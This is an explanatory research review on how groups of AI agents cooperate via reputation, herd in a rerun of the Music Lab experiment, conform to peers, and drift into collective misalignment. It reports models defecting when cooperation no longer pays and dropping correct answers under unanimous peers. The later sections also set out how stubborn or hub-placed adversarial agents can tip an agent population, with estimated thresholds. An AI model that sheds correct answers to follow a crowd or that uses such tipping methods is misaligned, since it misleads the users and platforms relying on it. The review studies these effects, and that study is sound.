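In the main test, the learner faced two opponents. One never helped, and the other helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought, but only 79% when each pair met just once. In that case, it still chose carefully whom to help but gave everyone the same rating. This illustrates the weak point in the proof for gossip, where recipients gain nothing from reporting truthfully. The opponents followed fixed rules, so the result shows that one agent can learn to fit into an established reputation system, which is easier than a group of learners creating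 one.

*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) trains the whole group at once and treats reputation as an opinion that spreads. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and updates it after seeing that agent behave well or badly. It then averages its opinion with those of its neighbours, meaning all agents within a set distance. An agent's neighbours change as agents move or join new groups.

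In Wu and Silva's prisoner's dilemma, with 15 agents in changing groups of five, agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while those without them consistently defected. How far opinions spread made little difference, probably because each agent saw four others act in every round and soon had first-hand knowledge of most of the population. But each agent's reward also included its reputation. Defecting earned one extra point per round, while going from the worst reputation to the best was worth two. The agents were therefore learning to earn a bonus for being well regarded, and did not have to discover that a good reputation brings better treatment.

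Their second game, Harvest, provides better evidence about how widely agents should share opinions of one another. Ten agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left, and can temporarily remove one another from the game. Reputation raised the average harvest from about 50 apples to more than 110. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the largest harvests but also the most unequal ones, perhaps because everyone then targeted the same few agents, who had little chance to recover. Sharing them only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit and avoided the extra inequality. In both games the agents always shared their true opinions, so neither game tests the effects of lying.

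### Does reasoning make agents less cooperative?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that better reasoning may undermine cooperation. In its experiment, seven agents running the same model each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Each agent chose how many to contribute to a common pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before its members shared it equally. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Agents could also choose a pool whose members could reward and punish one another.

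Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4. Zhu and colleagues dispute the conclusion, arguing that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives and cooperate when a good reputation makes it worthwhile.

The two sets of results conflict less than the two conclusions do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' names every round and did not let them talk, so no agent could earn a good reputation by contributing. Without gossip, agents in ALIGN could not earn one either, and all four reasoning models refused every time.

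Comparisons between different models are also hard to interpret, because o1-mini and Llama differ in much more than reasoning. The ALIGN experiments include a better comparison, between the same DeepSeek model with its thinking mode on and off. With gossip and a high discount factor, thinking raised cooperation from 94% to 100%. At a discount factor of 0.1, it lowered cooperation from 27% to zero. This matches the pattern that Zhu and colleagues describe, although the differences are modest.

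*Corrupted by Reasoning* reports a similar comparison in which, contrary to the title, agents contributed more when they reasoned more. The average contribution by o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But the extra effort did not make the group better off. At high effort, the average payoff was 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed. Contributions can only increase the group's total in this game, so the shortfall must have come from agents punishing one another.

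Zhu and colleagues instructed their agents to be self-interested, so a reasoning model that refused to help when helping didn't benefit it was following instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no such goal, yet many agents on o1 models still kept their tokens, which the incentive explanation does not account for. Reasoning may therefore make agents better at pursuing a goal they are given, and some reasoning models may also lean towards self-interest when they are given none.

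An operator who tells a reasoning agent to maximise profit should expect it to behave well only while a good reputation is useful to it. When agents could gossip, o4-mini helped 98% of the time in games with no known end and 2% of the time in games with a known end.

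## Do AI agents follow the crowd more than people do?

In the closest comparison so far, groups of AI agents followed the crowd more than groups of people did, although some of the more capable models came close to the human level. When a crowd chose badly early on, people tended to return to the better options, but AI agents often didn't.

### How sensible choices can add up to a wrong one

In the earlier example of two cup suppliers, buyers followed their own hint when the evidence was evenly balanced. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) has such buyers toss a coin instead, which makes the crowd wrong more often.

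Suppose that Alder is the better supplier and that each buyer's private hint is right 70% of the time. The first buyer follows its hint, so the second can infer that hint from the purchase. If the second buyer's own hint agrees, it buys from the same supplier. If not, the two hints cancel out and it tosses a coin. The chances that both buyers make the same choice are then:

- both choose Alder: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595
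- both choose Birch: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

In the other 21% of cases they choose differently, and the next pair starts afresh. Everyone copies the first pair that agrees, so the crowd settles on Birch with probability 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about one in four. In general, if hints are right with probability p, the crowd settles on the better supplier with probability p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)].

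A buyer who ignored the crowd would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing everyone else's purchases hardly helps. If buyers stuck to their own hints instead of tossing a coin, the crowd's error rate would fall to about 16%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that a little overconfidence can help a group, because a buyer who trusts its own hint too much reveals it to everyone else.

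This is an information cascade, a narrower kind of cascade than those described so far. It begins when a buyer's best choice no longer depends on its private information. After that, a thousand orders for Alder are no stronger evidence than the first two. Those two make it about 75% likely that Alder is better, and are only slightly stronger evidence than one hint. Cascades of this kind are therefore easy to break. If an inspector published a test result favouring Birch that was only as reliable as one hint, the next buyer with a hint for Birch would switch.

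In Banerjee's model, from the same year, people choose from a range of options, and some of them have no information. The group can still settle on an early choice that is wrong.

A good reputation can make the crowd wrong more often. Suppose everyone knows that the first buyer's hints are right 71% of the time, against 70% for the rest. The second buyer no longer faces a tie, so it copies the first regardless of its own hint, and so does everyone else. The whole crowd now depends on one hint and is wrong 29% of the time instead of 25%. The 2021 survey mentions an old remedy. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, so that junior judges could not simply follow senior ones.

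*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents also herd after a finite number of choices if they follow a particular protocol based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. Agents on real platforms don't follow such a protocol, so only experiments can show how they behave.

### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known experiment with people, often called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands in an online market. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded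 each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the worlds could differ only through chance and the participants' influence on one another.

In one version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In another, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Download counts made the popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs those would be. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among participants who saw no counts, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

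### The rerun with 168,480 agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026). They generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that no model could have learned from its training data which ones were popular. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw all 48 titles, picked exactly four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. An agent could not recommend a song it hadn't picked, so popularity could help a song twice, first by getting it read and then by getting it recommended.

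Each model had 17 worlds, and all the agents in a world ran on the same model:

- **Independent:** one world of 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order and no counts.
- **Weak influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far.
- **Strong influence:** eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts and a list sorted by them.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The agents acted one after another and never exchanged messages.

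Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Both start from a song's market share, its fraction of all the recommendations in a world. The first, Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares in an influence world differ from those in the independent world:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is a song's share in the influence world and q is its share in the independent world. Half a recommendation is first added to every song's count to avoid dividing by zero. The result is 0 if the shares are identical, and it is close to a direct measure of herding.

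Divergence grows faster than the shift in shares. Suppose there are only two songs, with equal shares in the independent world. If the shares shift to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02, using natural logarithms. If they shift to 90% and 10%, the shift is four times as large, but the divergence is about 0.37, or 18 times as large.

The second measure, unpredictability, compares the eight influence worlds with one another:

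unpredictability = average of |share in one world − share in another|, over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs

Averaged over the 13 models, divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Since divergence exaggerates large shifts, the agents' shares may have moved only two or three times as far as people's. Unpredictability under strong influence averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 between random halves of the independent world. Multiplying these figures by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs for it to match another. That share was about 57% between worlds under strong influence and about 7% between halves of the independent world.

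Models differed greatly. The eight that answered directly diverged 3.2 times as far as the five reasoning models under strong influence, and were more than twice as unpredictable as people. GPT-5 nearly matched the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, diverged more than eight times as much as people did. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

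### Early leads and whether they fade

If a group herds, its first few choices should predict the final result better than the songs' own appeal does. The first set of correlations in the table compares songs' shares in the influence worlds with their shares in the independent world, which measure their appeal. The second set compares songs' shares among the first 30 agents or people with their shares among everyone who came later.

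| Group | Appeal, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | above 0.99 |

In Gemma's worlds, an extreme case, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted those of the next 690 almost perfectly, while the songs' appeal hardly predicted them. In the reasoning models' worlds, by contrast, songs' popularity under strong influence matched their appeal more closely than it did among people.

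Part of this may be due to the agents' tastes. Even without counts, agents on reasoning models concentrated on far fewer songs than people did. Their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all songs have equal shares, averaged 0.53, compared with 0.19 among people. Clear favourites are harder to displace, and they make the first 30 agents' choices a good predictor of the later agents' choices even if no agent follows another.

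A better test of a runaway cascade is whether an undeserved lead fades. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people first saw information that heavily favoured inferior options, and found that the better options gained ground in every experiment. Hashemi and colleagues tested this by splitting each world's history in half and checking whether popularity matched appeal more closely in the second half. It did in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

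These human crowds were not in strict information cascades. If people had completely ignored their own taste, later downloads would have carried no information about quality, and the better songs could not have recovered.

The correlation rose in some of the models' worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still happen over a longer run. A small change may also mean something different for GPT-5 than for Gemma, because a world that matches the songs' appeal from the start has little to correct.

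More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines performance on many tasks. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Thirteen models are too few to show whether reasoning, size or some part of training caused the difference. If the trend continues, today's leading models, which are newer than all 13, should herd less on a task like this one. But less herding did not guarantee that a group would correct itself.

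### How fair is the comparison with people?

People listened to songs while agents read lyrics, which could explain part of the gap. If lyrics gave agents weaker reasons to prefer one song over another, the agents had more reason to rely on the counts.

A more important difference may be that participants in Music Lab downloaded songs for themselves, while the prompt asked agents whether they would recommend songs "to others". The number of earlier recommendations is better evidence of other people's tastes than of one's own, so some of what looks like excessive conformity may be a reasonable answer to the question.

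Agents also had to choose exactly four songs, about the average that people sampled. When Hashemi and colleagues let them choose 12, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Making the models' output less random didn't reduce herding.

Layout could affect the comparison in either direction. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and agents saw a list, so the ninefold gap comes from the less well-matched condition. Under strong influence, both saw a ranked list, but people were much more likely than most models to choose whatever was near the top, even when the order was random. People may therefore have responded less to the counts themselves than it appears, in which case the fourfold gap understates the difference. An MIT reanalysis of Music Lab, reported by MIT News in 2012, also suggested that the organisation of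 the test sites may have contributed as much as social influence to the unpredictable results.

Finally, every agent in a world ran on the same model. Personas add some variety, but a count that sways one agent will probably sway most of the others. Real platforms have agents on different models, and often people too, but this experiment didn't test such mixtures. Hashemi and colleagues also didn't give people the new task, so the evidence that some models herd far more than others is currently stronger than the evidence that models herd more than people.

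### What changes one agent's mind

Most other research tests a single agent by showing it what others supposedly answered. These tests follow a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people answered after hearing others agree on a plainly wrong answer. They conformed about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports a similar test of 12 language models, each facing seven peers. The models conformed 13.3% of the time on average when the peers were unanimous, and 14.1% when one peer gave the right answer.

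By this measure, models conform less than people to a unanimous crowd and more than people to a crowd with one dissenter. The levels are hard to compare because a prompt is very different from a room full of people, but the lack of an ally effect suggests why models conform. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which they feel pressure to agree. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) applies this distinction to models. An ally relieves the pressure of standing alone but barely changes the evidence, since six votes against one is nearly as strong as seven against none. The models' behaviour therefore fits informational influence better than normative influence.

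A model's confidence in its own answer also affects how readily it follows a peer. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave GPT-4o mini multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, and then told it that a peer had chosen a different one. The model switched 48% of the time when the peer gave the answer it had ranked second, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer it had ranked last. It switched most often when it had little confidence in its own answer and the peer's answer seemed likely. Cho and colleagues call the probability the model assigned to the peer's answer "perceived confidence", but it doesn't measure how confident the peer sounds.

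The model switched slightly more often for a peer with a graduate degree (51% of the time) than for one with a high school diploma (46%). In groups of five agents, prompts telling them to be "agreeable" or "stubborn" had almost no effect on factual questions.

Herding could even help these groups. Cho and colleagues combined several features that encourage agents to switch answers, including reasons for each peer's answer. All five agents then agreed on the right answer to 29% of the factual questions, up from 18% when the format was random. The reasons probably explain much of the gain, because agents can check them. Buyers in the cascade model also do far better when they can see one another's evidence as well as their choices.

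The results are worse when models see only their peers' answers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open models on 2,500 questions. Each model answered, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned a correct answer 62.9% of the time, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six were right, models corrected a wrong answer 51.5% of the time, up from 32.7%.

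Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them. But the right answer already had the most votes in the baseline, so unanimous peers had less room to improve on the baseline. The two figures also come from different questions, and those a model first got wrong are probably harder.

In the same study, on questions the models first got wrong, they switched to a different wrong answer 56.8% of the time if all the peers agreed on it, and to the right answer 51.5% of the time if all the peers agreed on that. These models seem to have followed a unanimous crowd about equally often whether it was right or wrong. But individual models differed widely. When all their peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer 95.5% of the time and Gemma 2 9B did so 18.4% of the time.

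Asking models to reason step by step reduced the first kind of error from 63.9% to 36.5%, but also made them less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reconsider at the end had the same drawback. Neither prompt helped models tell good peers from bad ones.

Popularity counts are closer to what agents see on a real platform. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) placed 558 agents, all running on one small Qwen model, on a simulated version of the Chinese social network Weibo. Agents could read, like, repost or quote posts. In the baseline condition, the odds that an agent would do more than read a post were about 100 times higher for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the post's earlier likes and reposts. But Peng and colleagues did not assign these counts at random, and a post that appeals to this model will keep collecting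 likes even if no agent looks at the count.

Varying what the prompt said about normal behaviour gave clearer evidence of cause and effect. Reposts made up less than 2% of the agents' active responses when the prompt included no such statement, and between 62% and 83% when it described reposting as typical. Some of this increase may be obedience, since agents tend to treat statements in their instructions as guidance on what to do.

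### Why conformity alone doesn't make a cascade

In most tests of a single agent, the researcher chooses the crowd's opinion. For a cascade to occur, each agent's choice must also change what the next agent sees. Even with this feedback, a group of agents that tend to conform may correct its own mistakes.

Suppose 60% of agents would choose song A over song B on their own, but by chance only two of the first ten choose A. Every later agent follows its own taste half the time and otherwise copies a random earlier agent. The next agent chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%. Since this is above A's current share of 20%, the share tends to rise towards 60%. After 1,000 agents, the expected gap between A's share and 60% has shrunk from 40 percentage points to about 4.

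Now suppose that agents still follow their own taste half the time, but otherwise choose whichever song is ahead. While B leads, each agent chooses A with probability 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. B will usually stay ahead, no matter how many more agents choose.

A test with unanimous peers can't distinguish those who copy a random peer from those who copy the majority. If all six peers choose B, both groups would get the same conformity score. Their behavior differs only when peers disagree. Cho and colleagues tested that case and found that the results depended on how they presented the peers' answers. When GPT-4o mini saw totals or percentages, it rarely switched if most peers agreed with it and switched much more often if most disagreed, which is close to following the majority. When it saw a list of individual answers, the gap between those switching rates was smaller.

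In the rerun of Music Lab, agents saw totals, similar to likes, stars and recommendation counts. GPT-4o mini was among the models for which songs' early leads lasted best. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices correlated at 0.99 with later ones, while the songs' own appeal correlated at only 0.15 with their popularity.

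## Can agents that are sound alone go wrong as a group?

A group of AI agents can settle on a position that the same agents would move away from if they started evenly split, and the group can stay there after the pressure that led to it has gone. The evidence so far comes from simple laboratory tasks, where going wrong usually means only that the group settles on something other than what its underlying model tends to favor.

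In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent held one of two opposed opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, listed the other 49 agents' opinions and asked the agent which opinion it wanted to support. Its answer then appeared in the list that later agents saw. The agents gave no reasons and had no memory of earlier steps, including their own previous opinions. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

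One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started with biological classification, some groups still settled on self-identification and others on biological classification. When 90% did, nearly every group ended up with biological classification. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for a stable state in which a group holds the position opposite to the one its members lean towards when they start evenly split.

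Not every pair or model behaved this way. Gemma groups returned to renewable energy no matter how few agents started with it, and groups running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification. By this definition, a group also can't go wrong from an even start. Something, such as a run of early luck or a deliberate campaign, first has to create a majority for the other side.

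### When a majority can hold a group against its leaning

De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of a group with one number, m, which is the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding opinion B. It is 1 if everyone holds A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone holds B. They measured how often an agent chose A at different values of m, and found that one formula fits almost all the models and pairs:

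P(m) = ½[tanh β(m + h) + 1]

P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. β measures conformity. Where the curve is steepest, each extra percentage point of agents holding A raises the agent's chance of choosing A by β percentage points. h is the model's own leaning, measured by the size of the opposing majority that cancels it out. If h = 0.2, an agent leans towards A but is equally likely to choose either opinion when 60% of the others hold B (m = −0.2).

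The table applies the formula to two leanings, both with β = 2.

| Others who hold A | Chance of choosing A if h = 0.2 | Chance of choosing A if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 8% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% | 23% |
| 30% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% |

If h = 0.3, the chance of choosing A is higher than A's current share in every row, so A's share grows from any of these starting points. If h = 0.2, the chance is lower than the current share at 10% and 20%. A group in which 20% hold A will therefore lose A supporters until only about 6% of the group hold A, even though each agent would choose A 69% of the time if the others were evenly split.

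The group stops changing when the chance of choosing A equals A's share, which is ½(1 + m). Setting this equal to P(m) gives the balance equation:

m = tanh β(m + h)

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the equation has three solutions. Two are stable: m = 0.98, where nearly everyone holds A, and m = −0.87, where about 94% hold B. The third, m = −0.43, is a tipping point. If more than about 72% of agents hold B, the group moves towards m = −0.87, and otherwise it returns to A. With h = 0.3, the only solution is m = 0.99, so a majority for B can't last.

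A group can get stuck only if β is above 1 and the leaning, in either direction, is smaller than this limit:

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27. β must be above 1 because, as explained earlier, a mistaken majority lasts only if agents follow it more often than they would by copying random peers.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and started ten groups per pair with 95% of agents on the side the model leaned against. The limit correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed on that side from the pairs where they returned to the side the model favored.

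For a real discussion to go wrong, the group must also start beyond its tipping point, so these percentages are not the chance of that happening. They also depend on the prompt's wording. The formula fitted under all five wordings De Marzo and colleagues tried, but changing the wording could move a pair from one side of the limit to the other. Tests with 20 to 500 agents suggested that larger groups are, if anything, easier to trap, because the leaning tended to weaken as the list of peers grew.

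Within each of three model families, the larger model usually conformed more. This seems to contradict the finding that more capable models herd less on song recommendations. One explanation is that agents choosing songs could read the lyrics, while these agents saw only other agents' opinions, so a model that read its prompt more carefully had no evidence except what the majority thought. De Marzo and colleagues also turned reasoning off or set it to its minimum wherever a model offered it, and reasoning models herded least on songs.

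### How many agents does it take to tip a group?

De Marzo and colleagues next added stubborn agents, which always supported one opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents towards biological sex classification, and the group kept that position after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy, even with 225 stubborn agents, the ordinary agents went back to their original position as soon as the stubborn ones were removed.

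According to the abstract, "small numbers of adversarial agents" can cause such a shift. But in this example, the stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group. The minimum needed was probably lower, since the same pair also flipped in a separate experiment that gradually raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents and never used more than 30. De Marzo and colleagues add that fewer than 10% are enough in some cases.

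Their theory shows when that is possible. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent. If all the stubborn agents support B, the ordinary agents respond to a combined opinion of

(m − z) ÷ (1 + z)

Substituting this for m on the right-hand side of the balance equation gives the value of z at which the state favouring A disappears. For β = 2 and h = 0.2, that value is about 0.40, so tipping 50 ordinary agents from A to B takes about 20 stubborn agents. Bringing the group back to A afterwards takes only two or three stubborn agents, because they push in the direction the model already leans.

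Even with no leaning, the threshold at β = 2 is about 0.19. Fewer than 10% of agents can push a large group against its leaning only if β is less than about 1.5 and the leaning is close to zero. The measured thresholds followed the theory closely, so "small numbers" is accurate for some cases but misleading for the typical attack.

On a real platform, though, one owner may easily supply even a large share of the agents in a discussion. The average owner on Moltbook had more than enough agents to outnumber the participants in a 50-agent discussion. A minority can also seem larger than it is by posting more often, since agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents hold them. Attacking an entire platform would be harder, because a threshold of 0.40 would mean 600,000 stubborn agents against 1.5 million ordinary ones.

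Stubborn agents may also break up a group's agreement even when they don't win the group over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small open models revised their beliefs in single exchanges, then used those measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Each agent held a graded belief, from 0% to 99% confidence in a claim, and heard from one neighbour at a time. When up to 10% of the agents refused to change their minds, the group's average belief moved by at most 15 percentage points, but the share of Llama 3.1 8B groups that reached agreement fell from 100% to zero. This doesn't contradict the theory of De Marzo and colleagues, in which stubborn agents usually need to make up more than 10% of a group to win it over. But it suggests that when agents can hold beliefs between yes and no, a failed attack may leave a group divided instead of unchanged.

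### Conventions that no single agent preferred

The leanings in these experiments were visible in a single agent. An earlier paper, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), found groups with a preference that their members did not seem to have when tested alone. Its agents played the naming game, a standard model of how conventions such as greetings or words arise. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds but doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.

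Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter with all four models tested. Groups of up to 200 did too. The agents received no reward for group-wide agreement, which arose because they kept trying to match their latest partners.

All the letters were equally good, yet some won far more often than others. With only two letters, Q and M, an agent running Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. It still had no clear preference in the second round. In the third, it chose M 56.3% of the time, and M spread from there.

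The bias came from how the model responded to particular memories. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. But the effect of two failures in a row depended on their order. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, a neutral agent would have chosen Q just as often, but the model's agents did so only 45.1% of the time. As agents began to succeed with M more often, more of them had a success with M to repeat.

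A follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), examined four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". With two words and five remembered rounds, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely a model was to choose each word. They then used these probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run on the model itself.

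In these experiments, groups could amplify a preference that single agents already had, create one among neutral agents, or reverse it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". Single agents' preferences between "her" and "his" were almost the same across all four models, but groups favoured "her" on two models and "his" on the other two.

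Larger groups were also more predictable. For one pair of words on GPT-4o, the favoured word won 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and always in groups of 1,000. A few early matches can decide the result in a small group, but these chance effects average out in a large one, so even a slight bias decides it. The outcome became certain at group sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

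Group bias is therefore hard to see in one agent, but it can be predicted from one agent's responses. Simulations that used only one agent's responses to possible memories closely matched groups of real agents. A test that starts with an empty memory will miss the bias because it covers only one of the 1,365 cases. In the opinion experiments, testing one agent is also enough, since β and h can be measured by showing it an invented majority.

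Agents might also agree for less interesting reasons. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that agents share a first guess about which name to pick, partly because they all see the names in the same order. When each agent saw its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long on seven of eight models and became unreliable on the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list, so their result doesn't depend on a shared order. Bin Tareaf also notes a dispute over whether models are repeating well-known experiments from their training data. Repeating them could explain why groups form conventions at all, but hardly why a group would prefer M to Q.

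A group can also abandon an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest share that converted everyone. That share ranged from 2% on Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% on Llama 2 70B. In the best-known human experiment, it was about 25%. As in the opinion experiments, the direction of change mattered a great deal. The letter a group tended to favour was harder to displace, and on Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the other letter without any committed agents.

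### When agents meet only their neighbours

In all these experiments except Dhayalkar's, every agent could see or meet every other. On real platforms, a few accounts have many contacts and most have few. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) therefore used networks to connect 10,000 simulated agents from the follow-up study and measured how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention.

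On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when they had random positions, 35% when they had the fewest contacts and 3% when they were the best-connected agents, or hubs. The average for hubs was higher, at 9%, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. A committed hub has more influence because it takes part in many more rounds and so puts its word into many more memories. An attacker on a real platform would still have to acquire these well-connected positions.

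A sparse network made the favoured word easier to overturn in groups of Phi-4 agents but harder in groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents. With committed agents in random positions, overturning it on Phi-4 required 29% of agents to be committed when everyone could meet, and 13% when each agent had four contacts. On Llama, the figures were 24% and 31%. Llama's least favoured words were far easier to replace. For six of nine word pairs on the most uneven network, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough.

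Dhayalkar, by contrast, found that the shape of the network hardly affected what groups came to believe. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. Dhayalkar's agents gained nothing by agreeing, whereas a naming-game agent gains by matching its neighbours, so its contacts determine which word works best. Each model in Dhayalkar's study also had its own tendency to raise or lower its belief after an exchange.

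With few neighbours, conformity may be too weak to trap a group. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) placed agents running on three small models on a grid. Each agent saw whether each of its four neighbours was in a "yes" or "no" state, then chose a state for itself. The fitted rule has the same form as that of De Marzo and colleagues, so the results can be converted to β and h. Where Llama 3.1 8B conformed most, β was about 1.4 and h was about 2, far above the limit of 0.11 on h for that β. Even four neighbours in the "no" state would not have cancelled its preference for "yes". However, the question had no subject matter, and models often prefer to answer "yes", so we may learn little from this about real opinions.

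Memory also affects how a group reaches agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash play the naming game, each with three neighbours and a memory of two, five or ten rounds. With a longer memory, groups took longer to settle on networks without tight clusters. On clustered networks they settled faster, but on several conventions rather than one. An agent with a long record of success among its neighbours has little reason to adopt a word from elsewhere. Memory might protect opinion groups in a similar way, since an agent that knew its own earlier view might be slower to join a majority. But it might also make a bad state harder to leave.

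### What counts as going wrong?

In the opinion experiments, a group is "aligned" if it holds whichever position its model leans towards, whereas in AI safety the word normally means that a system acts in line with human values or intentions. The 100 pairs include pro-life and pro-choice, on which people disagree, and six trivial ones such as cats and dogs. A group that switches sides has moved away from its model's leaning, but it has not necessarily become worse. Flint and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the misalignment they measure as internal to the coordination task.

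A group is most likely to get trapped on the pairs where the model's leaning is weakest. When Gemma had a strong leaning, as on renewable energy, the group recovered from any start. If refusing to help with a serious crime is a strong leaning, a false majority should have little lasting effect on it, but none of the 100 pairs tests such a refusal. The experiments also forced agents to choose one of two labels, whereas agents on a forum could decline to answer, ask for evidence or propose a third option.

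Each group also ran on a single model. Mixing models might not help much, because De Marzo and colleagues found that models tend to lean in the same direction, and a mixed group would still conform if its individual members did.

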